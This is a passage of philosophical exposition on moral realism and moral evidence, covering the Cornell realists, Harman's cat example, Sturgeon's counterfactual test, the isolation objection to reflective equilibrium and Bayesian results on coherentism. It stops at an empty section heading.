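Brink thinks people can test moral principles the way the French physicist Pierre Duhem thought physicists test theories. A physical theory predicts an observation only when physicists combine it with other assumptions, such as that their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they know that something in the combination is false, but not what. Brink says, in a passage Yasenchuk quotes, that "hypotheses can be tested only in bundles", so people have to vary the bundles to find out which part is false.

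For example, the principle that people should do whatever saves the most lives implies nothing about the surgeon until we add some facts: the transplants will work, the five patients will otherwise die, and nobody else will die as a result. Together, the principle and these facts imply that he should operate, which conflicts with the considered judgement that he should not.

A defender of the principle might reject the assumption that nobody else will die, since patients who hear about the operation may stay away from hospitals. We can test this by asking people about a surgeon whose act nobody will ever discover. If they still condemn him, the defender has to reject another assumption, the principle or the verdict. The defender might reject the verdict by arguing that people can't really imagine a secret that is certain to be kept. Brink's method allows him to challenge their reliability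 in cases of this kind.

Brink defends a form of utilitarianism, so such tests bear on his own theory. The verdict on the surgeon is a datum he has to explain or override.

Yasenchuk denies that moral principles can pass or fail an empirical test in this way. The surgeon example does not look empirical, since the principle conflicts with another moral judgement. That judgement counts as data only if Brink is right about its credibility.

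### Judging cases that never happened

Silverstein accepts that people test moral claims against cases, but thinks Brink has overlooked an important difference from science. Moral philosophers can use imaginary cases, while scientists need something real to observe. Brink says thought experiments play a larger role in ethics because it is often immoral, or too difficult, to set up the real situation. Silverstein replies that this misses the point, because a philosopher would not need to produce the real case even when she could do so easily and without wrongdoing. He asks how anyone can detect the wrongness of an operation that never took place if moral judgements detect facts as observations do.

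The realist's best answer is that wrongness depends entirely on the other facts of the case. Once Thomson has described the surgeon, the young man and the five patients in enough detail, watching them would reveal nothing more. People judge what would be wrong if the facts were as described.

Engineers make judgements of this kind. An experienced engineer may look at a drawing and say that the bridge would collapse. She doesn't need the bridge to exist, because she is applying what she has learned from real bridges rather than observing a collapse. The answer therefore suits Boyd, who treats intuitions as trained judgements, better than it suits Brink.

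### Boyd and Brink on the surgeon

Brink counts the verdict in the surgeon case as one of the data. People add it to their web of beliefs, alongside their factual beliefs, and see which principles fit. Boyd instead takes the data to be observations about human needs, and thinks the verdict draws on a moral understanding that people have already built up from such observations.

They also differ about what makes the verdict credible. Boyd would look at the judge's moral education, while Brink would ask whether she judged in good conditions and whether there is reason to think such conditions lead people to the truth. Someone with a terrible moral education could still be calm, impartial and well informed about the operation. Boyd would have an immediate reason to distrust her verdict, but Brink would first need to add the belief that upbringings like hers make people unreliable.

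Either Boyd or Brink could give up the verdict. Boyd might reject it if historians discovered that the intuition came from a practice that served doctors' interests and harmed patients. Brink might reject it if it conflicted with a principle that explained many other considered judgements, or if psychologists showed that people judge badly about cases involving knives and blood. On Brink's view, evidence about human welfare could also count against it. *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness* (Brink, 1984) had already argued that moral facts can depend on physical ones. Pomona College's *A Realist Reply* (2019) quotes his proposal that moral properties "are those which bear upon the maintenance and flourishing of human organisms". This is close to Boyd's view, so the two disagree much less about what goodness is than about what intuitions contribute to finding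 it.

Brink treats a considered judgement more like a barometer reading, which adds to the evidence already collected. Boyd thinks of moral intuitions as like an old fisherman's opinion that it will rain. A tourist should take that opinion seriously because it reflects what the fisherman has learned from years of watching the sky. But it is not a new measurement of the weather, and a meteorologist who already had all the fisherman's observations would gain little from hearing it.

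### Barber's objection from science

If moral judgements and scientific beliefs belong to a single web, each should be able to count as evidence about the other. Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, argues that scientific beliefs can count as evidence about moral judgements, but not the other way round.

One of his examples concerns fish. Marine biologists claim to have found in fish the behaviour and nerve structures that go with extreme pain in humans. Most people think that eating fish is permissible, that causing unnecessary pain is wrong, and that they could live happily without fish. If the biologists are right that people cause fish enormous pain by eating them, these beliefs cannot all be true. The studies may give someone a reason to stop eating fish, but it would be absurd for her to reply that the studies are probably wrong because eating fish is permissible.

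Barber's argument, which he directs at coherentists in general, runs as follows.

1. On the coherentist view, a considered judgement about a case has some support of its own, beyond what it gets from principles and the facts of the case.
2. A belief with support of its own counts at least a little against any claim that conflicts with it, including a scientific claim.
3. Some scientific claims do conflict with firm moral judgements, once we add background assumptions that people accept.
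4. Moral judgements never count as evidence against scientific claims.
5. So judgements about cases have no support of their own, and the coherentist is wrong about how moral evidence works.

In the fourth premise, Barber denies only that the moral judgement makes the theory less likely to be true. He allows that a shocking conclusion can be a good reason to check a study for mistakes, particularly in a field such as research on race and intelligence, which has a long history of shoddy work. He also allows governments to demand stronger evidence before acting on a theory if a mistake would do great harm.

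Anti-realists can explain this easily. If moral judgements are not a trustworthy source of objective truths, nobody should expect to refute biologists with them. Barber is inclined towards realism, but thinks realists can avoid the problem only by accepting that general principles, which people know without observation, support verdicts about cases and get no support from them. Thomson would then have been wrong to use her verdict on the bystander as evidence against Foot's principle. At most, the case could have helped her discover which principle she already accepted.

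### Replies open to Brink

Brink could say that moral evidence is real but weak, so scientific evidence always outweighs it. Barber answers with a case where the data support two scientific theories about equally. Physicists, for example, have struggled to find evidence for or against the hypothesis that there are many universes. Even then, he says, a moral judgement that fits only one of the theories should not lead us to prefer that theory. If he is right, moral judgements have no weight at all in science.

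Another reply is that people do sometimes draw factual conclusions from moral premises. Suppose an archaeologist learns that a regime was brutally oppressive in 4500 BCE and wonders whether it survived for another century. Its oppressiveness is some evidence that it did not. Barber answers that the archaeologist could describe what the regime did to its subjects, and how they felt about it, without judging whether it was wrong, and her evidence would be just as strong.

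A better reply is that moral judgements about cases already assume the non-moral facts. Barber illustrates this with someone who wants pizza and believes the nearest town has a pizzeria, so a trip there seems sensible. He then vaguely remembers hearing that the pizzeria has closed. He can't argue that it must be open because the trip is sensible, since the trip is sensible only if the pizzeria is open. Similarly, people think eating fish is permissible partly because they assume fish don't suffer much.

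Barber accepts this explanation but thinks a coherentist cannot use it. If the permission to eat fish gets all its support from a principle and an assumption about fish, it has no support of its own, so people cannot use it to test the principle.

Brink can answer that Barber's argument fails to separate the belief that fish feel no significant pain from the conditional judgement that if they feel none, people may eat them. The conditional judgement can have initial credibility because the person made it in good conditions, and it implies nothing about whether fish feel pain. If biologists show that fish do feel significant pain, the person can keep the conditional judgement and give up eating fish. The verdict on the surgeon is already conditional, so it cannot conflict with any finding in medicine, though it can count against a principle about saving lives.

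Barber considers a similar defence, on which verdicts about imaginary cases have support of their own, unlike verdicts about real cases. He replies that people use the same mental capacities for both. That is a good reason not to separate the two kinds of case, but both include the conditional judgement. Someone horrified by a visit to an abattoir may learn what happens to the animals and also judge that such treatment is wrong. A zoologist could dispute what the visitor thinks she saw, and the judgement that such treatment would be wrong does not help settle that dispute.

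The likelihood ratio gives the same result. Suppose a woman has assumed since childhood that fish feel nothing, and would have assumed it even if it were false. The chance that she approves of eating fish is 95% whether they suffer or feel nothing. The ratio is 1, so her approval is no evidence about whether fish suffer. It could still be evidence against a principle that forbids eating animals even when they feel nothing.

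This defence limits the comparison with observation, as another of Barber's examples helps to show. A man who sees a stick in water for the first time thinks it is bent. A physicist can remove his evidence only by explaining why the stick looks bent, whereas a biologist can remove someone's reason for thinking that she may eat fish just by showing that she was wrong about fish. Barber concludes that the moral judgement never had any independent support. On the conditional reading, the biologist's finding does not affect that support, because it was support for a judgement about what would be permissible if she were right about fish. But the man can learn something new about the stick by looking at it, whereas a moral judgement takes its facts as given. Considered judgements can therefore test principles, as observations do, without providing new information about the rest of the world.

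There may be exceptions. A fishmonger who has handled live fish for thirty years might feel that a common way of killing them is cruel, without being able to say what she has noticed. Her unease is some evidence that the fish suffer, because she would be less likely to feel it if they did not. Barber could reply that the evidence is what she noticed, not her moral opinion. Boyd could easily accept that reply, since he regards an intuition as a sign of what someone has learned by observation.

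## Whether moral facts explain moral judgements

Brink's method works only if moral facts help to explain people's moral judgements. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman had already argued that they do not seem to in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977).

Harman begins with the principle that it is better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. A doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others, and it seems right for her to save the five. But the principle also implies that she should cut up a healthy man in Room 306 to save five patients. This is much the same case as Thomson's surgeon, and Harman agrees that the doctor must not do it.

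So far Harman has tested the principle only against people's feelings about imagined cases. Physicists can also run real experiments, and he asks whether anyone can test a moral principle against the world in the same way.

### A proton and a burning cat

If you come round a corner, see some children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and immediately think that this is wrong, Harman calls your judgement a moral observation. He means an opinion formed directly on perceiving something, without conscious reasoning. The judgement is theory-laden, but Harman does not object to that, since even to see that the children are burning a cat, you need to know what children, cats and petrol are.

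Harman compares someone making a moral judgement with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." It is reasonable to explain this thought by supposing that a proton passed through the chamber and caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one.

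Harman thinks we can explain your judgement that burning the cat is wrong by citing the burning cat and your moral upbringing. He sees no reason to add that burning the cat really is wrong. He also doesn't see how its wrongness could affect your eyes, as light from a vapour trail affects the physicist's. He sets out roughly the following argument for *nihilism*, the view that there are no moral facts.

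1. People can have evidence for claims of a certain kind only if such claims sometimes help to explain why people observe what they do.
2. Moral claims never help to explain this, because non-moral facts and the observer's psychology are enough.
3. So people have no evidence for their moral opinions.

Your "observation" here could mean either what you thought, that the children are acting wrongly, or the event of your thinking it. If the children are acting wrongly, that supports the principle that causing needless suffering is wrong, and Harman accepts that people test principles against judgements in this way. His argument is about the event. Someone who offers a moral judgement as evidence of a moral fact has to explain why the person made the judgement, and Harman thinks the moral fact is not part of that explanation.

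Harman considers the possibility that the children burn the cat *because* it is wrong, so that the wrongness explains what they do and therefore what you see. He replies that their belief that it is wrong would explain their behaviour just as well if the belief were false. He also argues that mathematics has indirect support that ethics seems to lack. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they see, and Harman can find no explanation of an observation that needs a moral principle in the same way.

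Harman did not accept the argument for nihilism as it stands, because he thought its first premise was too strong. Claims about the average American never explain what anyone observes about a particular American, but people can still have evidence for them, because facts about the average American are just facts about Americans combined in a certain way. Moral facts might similarly be made up of facts about people's interests and roles.

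Harman saw two difficulties with this. First, nobody can define wrongness exactly in terms of natural facts, whereas statisticians can define the average American exactly. Nobody can define colours that way either, but we still use them in everyday explanations, as when we say that a yellow object looks green because the light on it is blue. Second, he could think of no case where it would be equally useful to explain a moral observation by what is actually right or wrong.

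### Sturgeon's test

The best-known reply is Nicholas Sturgeon's *Moral Explanations* (1985). Philosophers often call Sturgeon, Boyd and Brink the "Cornell realists" because all three studied or worked at Cornell University (Brogaard and Slote).

Sturgeon's main example is Hitler. We naturally say that Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain why he ordered the extermination of the Jews. Someone who learns about the order concludes that he was depraved. If the depravity helped to produce the order, and the order helped to produce the belief, then the depravity helps to explain the belief. Sturgeon returned to the example in "Moral Explanations Defended", his chapter in Dreier's *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory* (2006), where he argues that Harman has to deny that Hitler's depravity explains even what Hitler did. Nick Zangwill, his opponent in the volume, disagrees.

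Sturgeon proposes a *counterfactual test* for whether a moral fact is relevant to explaining something. If the fact is completely irrelevant, the thing would have happened even without it. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* describes how he applies the test. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led to his orders, so he would not have given them. If slavery had been less bad, enslaved people would have suffered less, and the American anti-slavery movement would probably have grown more slowly. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been engaged in pointless cruelty, and you would probably not have condemned them.

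These answers rely on *supervenience*, the principle that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If burning this cat is wrong, so is any act exactly like it in every non-moral respect. To imagine the children doing nothing wrong, we therefore have to imagine them doing something else, such as drying the cat with a towel.

Some judgements fail the test. Sturgeon allows that a man might hate children so much that he thinks they must be up to no good whenever they are having fun. He would condemn these children whatever they were doing to the cat, so the wrongness of their act does not explain his judgement. Whether someone's judgements respond to wrongness is therefore usually an empirical question, and Sturgeon thinks most people's do.

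### Setting the theory aside

Harman may instead have meant to compare the actual case with one in which the petrol, the flames and the cat's pain are exactly the same, but none of this is wrong. You would still condemn the children. Sturgeon accepts this, but he says that the physicist is in the same position. Because of his training, the physicist would think "proton" on seeing the trail even if his theory were badly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons.

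If we set moral theory aside, wrongness is no longer part of the explanation, but the same is true of the proton if we set physical theory aside. Sturgeon thinks that if we let the physicist rely on his theory, we should also let people rely on the central parts of their moral outlook, unless we were already moral sceptics. In Dreier's volume, he adds that people can want different things from an explanation. Someone who wants the explanation least likely to be mistaken will leave out both the proton and the wrongness. Someone who wants to fit the judgement into a wider picture of the world can include both.

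The likelihood ratio helps to show what a moral judgement is evidence for. Suppose a woman objects to 95% of the cruel acts she sees and 5% of the harmless ones, and you hear her shout "That's wrong!" from behind a wall. If cruel acts are wrong and harmless ones are not, the ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19, so her shout is good evidence that someone is doing something wrong. Now suppose you can already see the children burning the cat, but you doubt that cruelty to animals is wrong. She is 95% likely to object whether or not such cruelty is wrong, so the ratio is 1 and her shout is no evidence about whether your doubt is justified.

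Her judgements can therefore be evidence about particular acts for someone who already accepts a moral principle, without being evidence for the principle. Harman had granted that anyone who already believes causing unnecessary suffering is wrong can treat the sight of the burning cat as evidence of wrongdoing. But he thought a physicist's report of a trail could also support the theory of protons itself, because the theory explains the trail and the trail explains the report.

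Sturgeon is right that a single report would not persuade anyone who doubts that protons leave such trails. But physicists can answer that doubt in other ways. For example, a magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle, so they can predict how a proton's trail will curve and then check whether it does. The parallel with the physicist is complete only if people can also check their moral principles against something besides the judgements those principles produce. Boyd proposes checking them against observations of human needs.

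### Shadows and traffic jams

Harman returned to the subject in 1986, and Thomson wrote about it in 1996. According to Sturgeon, both denied that the counterfactual test is enough to show that wrongness influences anyone's judgement. They worried that moral properties might be *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they are produced by other things but have no effects of their own.

Something could pass the test without explaining the outcome. A tree falls on a greenhouse on a sunny day, and its shadow sweeps across the lawn. If the shadow had not moved across the lawn, the greenhouse would still be standing, because the tree would not have fallen, but the shadow did not break the glass. Wrongness might be like the shadow. The cruelty of an act might produce both its wrongness and your judgement that it is wrong, without the wrongness explaining the judgement.

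Critics have used supervenience to argue against moral explanations. Suppose injustice seems to have provoked a revolution. Something about the society made it unjust, perhaps how it shared out benefits and burdens. That distribution also seems enough to explain the revolution, so the injustice appears to add nothing to the explanation.

The realist can answer that an act's natural features *constitute* its wrongness, as stationary cars constitute a traffic jam, rather than producing it as a by-product. A traffic jam makes someone late for work by means of the cars, but the jam is still a cause of the lateness. Naturalists can then also explain supervenience, the principle that two acts alike in all their natural features must be alike morally. In the same way, two roads with the same cars stuck in the same places must both be jammed. Moore accepted supervenience too, but, as Brogaard and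 Slote point out, philosophers who share his view that goodness is not a natural property have to treat supervenience as a brute fact.

Sturgeon argues that the critics' reasoning would make far too many things epiphenomenal. Many philosophers think that mental states supervene on physical states, and that those physical states are enough to make someone in pain wince. Hardly any conclude that pain never makes people wince. Biological and social facts raise the same problem. Philosophers disagree about how to solve it, but Sturgeon sees no reason to hold ethics alone to a stricter standard.

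Some critics reply that pain is different, because people seldom know which physical states underlie a pain but usually know which features of an act made them call it wrong. They could explain their judgement by those features and leave out the wrongness. Robert Audi, for example, suggests that a historian could attribute a revolution to seizures of land, arbitrary curfews and police brutality without mentioning injustice.

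Sturgeon notices that "arbitrary" and "brutality" are already moral words. Audi had anticipated this, and suggested that the historian could say instead that soldiers occupied farmland, cleared the streets at night and clubbed people who were not protesting. Sturgeon answers that soldiers might occupy farmland as part of a just land reform. The historian would have to add detail to rule out such possibilities, and she might need moral words to do it.

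This reply only partly succeeds. The historian could explain why people revolted by describing what the soldiers did and how angry it made them, as Barber's archaeologist could. She does not need a description that guarantees the society was unjust.

Sturgeon's better example is the American anti-slavery movement. A good explanation includes the details that made a difference and leaves out the rest. If the campaigners were responding only to a particular feature of slavery, such as the whippings, historians should name that feature. If they would have opposed many different kinds of injustice, "injustice" may describe the cause more accurately than any list of particular features. Sturgeon thinks the movement's early alliance with campaigners for women's rights, and its later break with them, are relevant evidence, but he doesn't say which explanation they support. Harman could still say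 that the campaigners' shared *idea* of injustice explains what they opposed, whether or not the idea was correct.

Sturgeon also doubts that it matters how much people know about the underlying features. If neuroscientists discovered which state of the nervous system constitutes pain, pain would still make people wince. Similarly, knowing which features make an act wrong does not stop its wrongness from having effects.

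### From "can" to "do"

If naturalism is true, we can explain how a moral fact could cause a moral judgement. Suppose the wrongness of burning the cat consists in the pointless cruelty. The cruelty makes the cat scream, and you hear the scream and condemn the children. This partly answers Yasenchuk's complaint that nobody has explained how moral facts cause moral judgements.

The explanation depends on having identified the right natural features, and the counterfactual test does not help us identify them. Suppose a man was brought up to believe that it is wrong for women to travel alone. He sees a woman alone on a train and condemns her. By his standards, if she had not been acting wrongly, she would have had an escort, and then he would not have condemned her. His judgement passes the test just as yours does. We would say that wrongness does not explain his verdict, because she is doing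 nothing wrong. But we cannot decide which of you is responding to a moral fact unless we already know something about which acts are wrong.

This kind of explanation is also harder to give for Harman's other case, the imagined doctor. Silverstein's objection about imaginary cases applies, since an operation that never took place cannot have caused anyone to condemn it. At most, people's experience of real violence and broken trust has shaped the moral sense they use to judge the doctor. Harman also found it difficult to say which natural facts could make the operation wrong, because it would serve the interests of five people and defeat those of one.

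A realist who thinks that moral facts cause nothing could instead reject Harman's link between evidence and explanation. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, argues that a claim need not explain an observation to gain support from it. For example, dark clouds are evidence that it will rain this evening, although the evening's rain does not explain the clouds. This example does not refute Harman's first premise, because rain does explain other things people see, such as wet pavements. McGrath concludes that even such a realist can agree that experience confirms moral claims in the way it confirms scientific ones. She still thinks some non-moral explanations differ from moral ones in an important way.

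Sturgeon's defence shows that naturalists can consistently say that moral facts cause moral judgements. Whether they cause a particular judgement depends on its history. Many people have condemned slavery because they saw what it did to the enslaved, and if that suffering is part of what made slavery wrong, then slavery's wrongness helps to explain their judgement. Belief in the divine right of kings seems to have come much more from the interests of kings than from any moral fact. Unease about pushing a man off a footbridge may come from our evolutionary past, and a naturalist who wants to use that unease as evidence has to find out whether anything that makes pushing wrong helped to produce the unease.

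## The isolation objection

An imaginary society has three hereditary ranks: priests, traders and labourers. Its members judge that it is wrong for a labourer to draw water from the priests' well, and that a court should fine a priest for assault but flog a labourer for the same offence. They explain both judgements by the principle that people deserve respect in proportion to their rank. When someone notices that labouring women nurse the priests' babies, which the rules on contact between ranks seem to forbid, they decide that a child has no rank until its naming day. They add a theory that each soul enters the rank it earned in an earlier life. They also believe that elderly priests make the best moral judges, because such men are calm, learned and free from want. Eventually their judgements, principles and background theories fit together.

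These people have reached a wide reflective equilibrium. If the ranks are unjust, they may never find out, however carefully they keep adjusting their beliefs to fit together. The *isolation objection* is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still have no connection to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a serious problem for any coherence theory, because coherence is a relation among a person's beliefs and seems to give no guidance about anything outside them.

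A related worry, the *alternative systems objection*, is that for any coherent set of beliefs, someone could think of another that is just as coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough to justify beliefs, both sets would be equally justified. The two objections need different answers. If somebody proved that the caste morality was the only fully coherent one, it would have no equally coherent rival, but the people who hold it would be no closer to knowing whether the ranks are just. Conversely, a surveyor whose map comes from measurements need not worry that a novelist could draw an equally consistent map of an imaginary island.

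A defender of reflective equilibrium can partly answer the worry about alternatives, because people already hold moral beliefs when they choose between moral systems. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines two contradictory packages of judgements, principles and background theories, each perfectly coherent, with no relevant considerations outside them. If someone accepts the first package after full reflection, the only thing that favours it over the second is that she believes it. Knight concludes that holding a judgement provides some justification by itself, so the method is not purely coherentist. This gives her a reason to favour the first package, but it does not answer the isolation objection, since the members of the caste society believe their package too.

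### Fictions and prejudices

The American philosopher Richard Brandt made this complaint about reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asking, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" He argued that a more coherent set of beliefs is better justified only if some of the beliefs have initial credibility, for instance because they report observations, and that holding a moral conviction firmly does not give it that credibility.

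The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare complained in 1981 that the equilibrium might be between "forces which might have been generated by prejudice". Peter Singer had gone further in 1974. He thought our intuitions about particular cases probably come from religions we have discarded, warped views of sex and the body, and customs that once helped a group to survive.

Singer's charge is stronger than Brandt's. Brandt argues that nobody has given a reason to think the likelihood ratio of a moral conviction is above 1, while Singer offers reasons to think it isn't.

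Knight replies to Brandt that a considered judgement is at least weak evidence, because nobody can rule out the view that moral truths depend on what people believe when they judge without distortion. If that view is right, a considered judgement is more likely to be true than a claim nobody believes. Knight adds that removing distortions might also bring people closer to the truth if realism is correct. The first point gives realists little support because it depends on the possibility that realism is false. The second works only if undistorted moral thinking tends towards the truth, which Brandt doubts.

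The epistemologist Ted Poston defends a similar view about all beliefs. According to Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of his 2014 book, he accepts that coherence cannot raise the probability of beliefs that have no initial probability, and he thinks believing a claim gives it some merit. This view gives the priests' beliefs about rank the same initial merit as anyone else's beliefs about equality, though it may still be a sensible account of where inquiry has to start.

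Other defenders say the critics focus too much on the judgements people start with. Those judgements may be poor, but the method can correct them, perhaps all of them. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, calls this the corrective reply and finds something close to it in Rawls, Daniels and Brink. In Knight's demanding version, people must examine the views of other societies, try to explain the differences, and seek out experiences that offset the biases of their upbringing. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women.

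Fanselow thinks the reply is on the right track but fails as it stands because of the dogmatist, his name for someone who holds one moral belief so strongly that she would give up any other to keep it. When another belief conflicts with that one, the method requires her to revise one of the two but lets her choose which, so she always revises the other one. Fanselow would instead require people to keep whichever belief contributes more to the coherence of the whole set. He measures coherence by whether the beliefs are consistent, how closely they support one another, and how wide a range of questions they settle.

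This rule would defeat a dogmatist whose favourite belief has few connections with her other beliefs, but it would do little against the caste society's belief in rank. The society's law, religion and rules about who may touch whom all depend on that belief, so it would be one of the last that anyone following Fanselow's rule would give up.

Coherentists can also deny that the objection bears on justification. Sayre-McCord points out in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* that someone can be justified in holding massively false beliefs, as the victim of a deceiving demon might be. He thinks a person who approaches wide reflective equilibrium has better justified beliefs, but he denies that coherence alone is a reason to think them true. Michael DePaul answers Brandt similarly in *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*. He argues that no method other than reflective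 equilibrium leads to rational moral beliefs, but he doesn't guarantee that it leads to the truth. Both replies could defend a thoughtful priest against the charge of irrationality. Boyd and Brink need a stronger reply, because they think moral inquiry can discover facts.

Daniels had given a reply in 1979 that suits a realist better. As Fanselow reports it, Daniels pointed out that scientists also began with observations they could not yet show to be reliable. They built theories to organise and explain those observations, and eventually the theories also explained how light affects the eye and why eyesight is usually reliable. Moral inquiry might similarly come to explain why considered judgements are reliable, though it cannot do so yet.

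Fanselow considers this a real possibility but finds the reply inconclusive. Daniels gave no hint of what the account would look like, whereas his opponents have detailed explanations according to which moral judgements are unreliable. The psychologist Joshua Greene, for example, argues that many moral judgements are emotional responses to morally irrelevant features of a case.

People also had good reason to trust their eyes long before anyone understood optics, because they could test what they saw. A hunter who thought he saw a deer behind a bush could walk over and touch it, and if he was often wrong, his family went hungry. Daniels's comparison would be more persuasive if moral judgements had passed a similar test while still lacking an explanation.

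### How much agreement can do

If moral judgements individually have only a little credibility, perhaps their agreement can make up for that. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that coherence works in this way, comparing beliefs to witnesses in court. Several witnesses who independently tell the same story can be enough for a conviction even if none of them would be enough alone. Lewis required each report to count at least slightly in favour of the story.

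Suppose one of ten people committed a burglary, and all ten are equally likely. Jones is one of them, so the probability that he did it is 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. A witness who saw the burglar in poor light names the right person one time in seven and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If Jones did it, the chance that she names him is 1/7, about 14.3%. If he didn't, the chance is 6/7 × 1/9, about 9.5%. A report from her that names Jones therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

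Now add more witnesses like her who have not conferred. Suppose that, given whether Jones did it, what one witness says makes no difference to what another is likely to say. Their likelihood ratios then multiply:

*posterior odds = prior odds × Lⁿ*

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio of each report and *n* is the number of witnesses who name Jones. With five witnesses, *Lⁿ* is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Multiplying that by 1/9 gives odds of about 0.84 to 1, a probability of roughly 0.46.

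A person who saw nothing and guesses will name Jones 10% of the time whether or not he did it, so her ratio is 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, a thousand such people could all name Jones and the probability would stay at 0.10. The ratio could even be below 1 if burglars tend to bribe witnesses to accuse somebody else, because people may then be more likely to name Jones when he is innocent. The table gives the probability that Jones did it for each kind of witness.

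| Witnesses who name Jones | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The same arithmetic applies to people who independently judge that a practice is wrong. Enough of these judgements can make a strong case if each is even slightly more likely when the practice is wrong, but if they are no more likely, the number of people who agree is not evidence. In ethics, it is also plausible that people are less likely to judge a practice wrong when it is wrong. Those who profit from an unjust arrangement have a motive to teach everyone that it is just, so that belief could be more common where it is false.

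Lewis's comparison may also make moral agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is. Witnesses usually agree about details, and they could have given many others. Suppose there were a thousand suspects instead of ten, and each witness still named the right one a seventh of the time. Two witnesses who both named Jones would then raise the probability that he did it from 0.001 to about 0.97, whereas with ten suspects they raise it only from 0.10 to 0.20. There are only two possible verdicts on Thomson's surgeon, that he may operate or that he may not, so two people who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time.

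### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Laurence BonJour, whose work Brink drew on, thought Lewis required too much. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he claimed that witnesses need no initial credibility. As long as their reports were independent, agreement would be enough to make the story believable.

A report too weak to act on can still make a small difference, and small differences add up. One witness with a ratio of 1.5 leaves it very unlikely that Jones did it, so her report is easily mistaken for worthless, but ten such witnesses make a strong case. *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism* draws a related distinction between how probable or justified a claim is and how much force it has as confirmation. Someone may be almost certain that labourers deserve less respect, yet her certainty may be no evidence that they do.

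Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that BonJour's claim is false if "independent" means what it meant in the calculation. His paper *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* sets out three assumptions that cannot all be true.

1. Neither witness's report, taken alone, changes the probability of the claim.
2. The two reports together raise it.
3. Once it is settled whether the claim is true, one report does not affect the probability of the other.

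The first assumption gives each report a likelihood ratio of 1. The third makes the ratio for the pair 1 × 1, so the second assumption must be false. A review of Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his version of the result as a problem for BonJour in particular. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published related theorems in 2003. Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) says philosophers have taken these results to show that reports must individually confirm a claim before their agreement can add anything. He thinks the results have a more limited significance.

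Other theorems show that, on similar assumptions, no measure of coherence makes the more coherent of two sets of reports always more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are equally reliable. Huemer questions the assumption that coherence depends only on the reports' content. Two reports naming Jones have the same content whether they come from two witnesses or from one witness repeating himself, but only the reports from two witnesses count as agreement. Similarly, someone could study every doctrine of the caste morality without learning whether it came from many people's separate judgements or from one priest's opinion that everyone else repeated.

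Huemer also came to think that coherentists could escape his proof. In *Weak bayesian coherentism*, Huemer (2007) derived a condition under which two witnesses with no individual credibility can support a claim by agreeing. The coherentist gives up the third assumption and requires only that, once the first witness has made her report, the second is more likely to make the same report if the claim is true than if it is false. This condition, called *evidential independence*, still excludes a witness who copies the other.

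For example, suppose that when a claim is true, two witnesses either both assert it or both keep quiet, with equal probability. When it is false, exactly one of them asserts it, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. Each witness then asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, so one report alone is no evidence either way. But if both assert the claim, it must be true, and it must also be true if both keep quiet. Huemer found that in every case of this kind, the claim becomes more probable when neither witness asserts it, a result he assumed coherentists would not want.

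He solved this by reinterpreting what it means for a witness to have no credibility of her own. On the new reading, one witness's report makes no difference if the other witness does not back it up. This removes the oddity, but it also gives each witness some credibility. Suppose you have heard only the first witness. The probability will end up higher than it was before anyone spoke if the second witness backs her up, and the same as it was if he doesn't, so you should already be slightly more confident than you were.

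Probability theory therefore does not rule out coherentism. Huemer now says so himself, although he still finds coherentism implausible. Moral realists who rely on this defence still face the original problem, because they would have to show that people are more likely to agree on a moral claim when it is true than when it is false. The priests could easily have agreed about the ranks whether or not they were right.

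### BonJour's observation requirement

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, BonJour denied in 1985 that coherence was sufficient for justification. He added an *observation requirement* to deal with the isolation objection. The requirement concerns *cognitively spontaneous* beliefs, which occur to a person without inference or choice, as when a birdwatcher looks up and believes there is a heron on the river. BonJour held that a person's beliefs about the world can be justified only if she also believes that a reasonable variety of her spontaneous beliefs are reliable.

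Someone who meets this requirement keeps having beliefs she did not choose, and she has committed herself to taking them seriously even when they conflict with what she already believes. BonJour thought that if her beliefs nevertheless stay coherent over a long period, the best explanation is that they are roughly true.

Moral intuitions are spontaneous too, so the priests could meet a moral version of the requirement. A priest who sees a labourer at the wrong well feels at once that the man is doing wrong, and he regards such reactions as reliable. They fit his principles year after year, but an obvious explanation for this fit, which has nothing to do with truth, is that his parents trained him to have the reactions that the principles call for. Observation is different because no one's upbringing can determine whether there will be a heron on the river this morning.

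Some moral intuitions surprise the people who have them. A priest's son watching a flogging might find himself thinking it is wrong, despite everything he has learned. His reaction is a better candidate for evidence than his father's, because it did not come from the morality it conflicts with. It might still come from an equally unreliable source, such as squeamishness about blood.

Critics have also objected that the requirement cannot answer the isolation objection and remain coherentist. If a person need only believe that her spontaneous beliefs are reliable, that belief may be as isolated from the world as the others. If her spontaneous beliefs must actually be reliable, then something other than coherence connects them to the world.

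### Beliefs about who judges well

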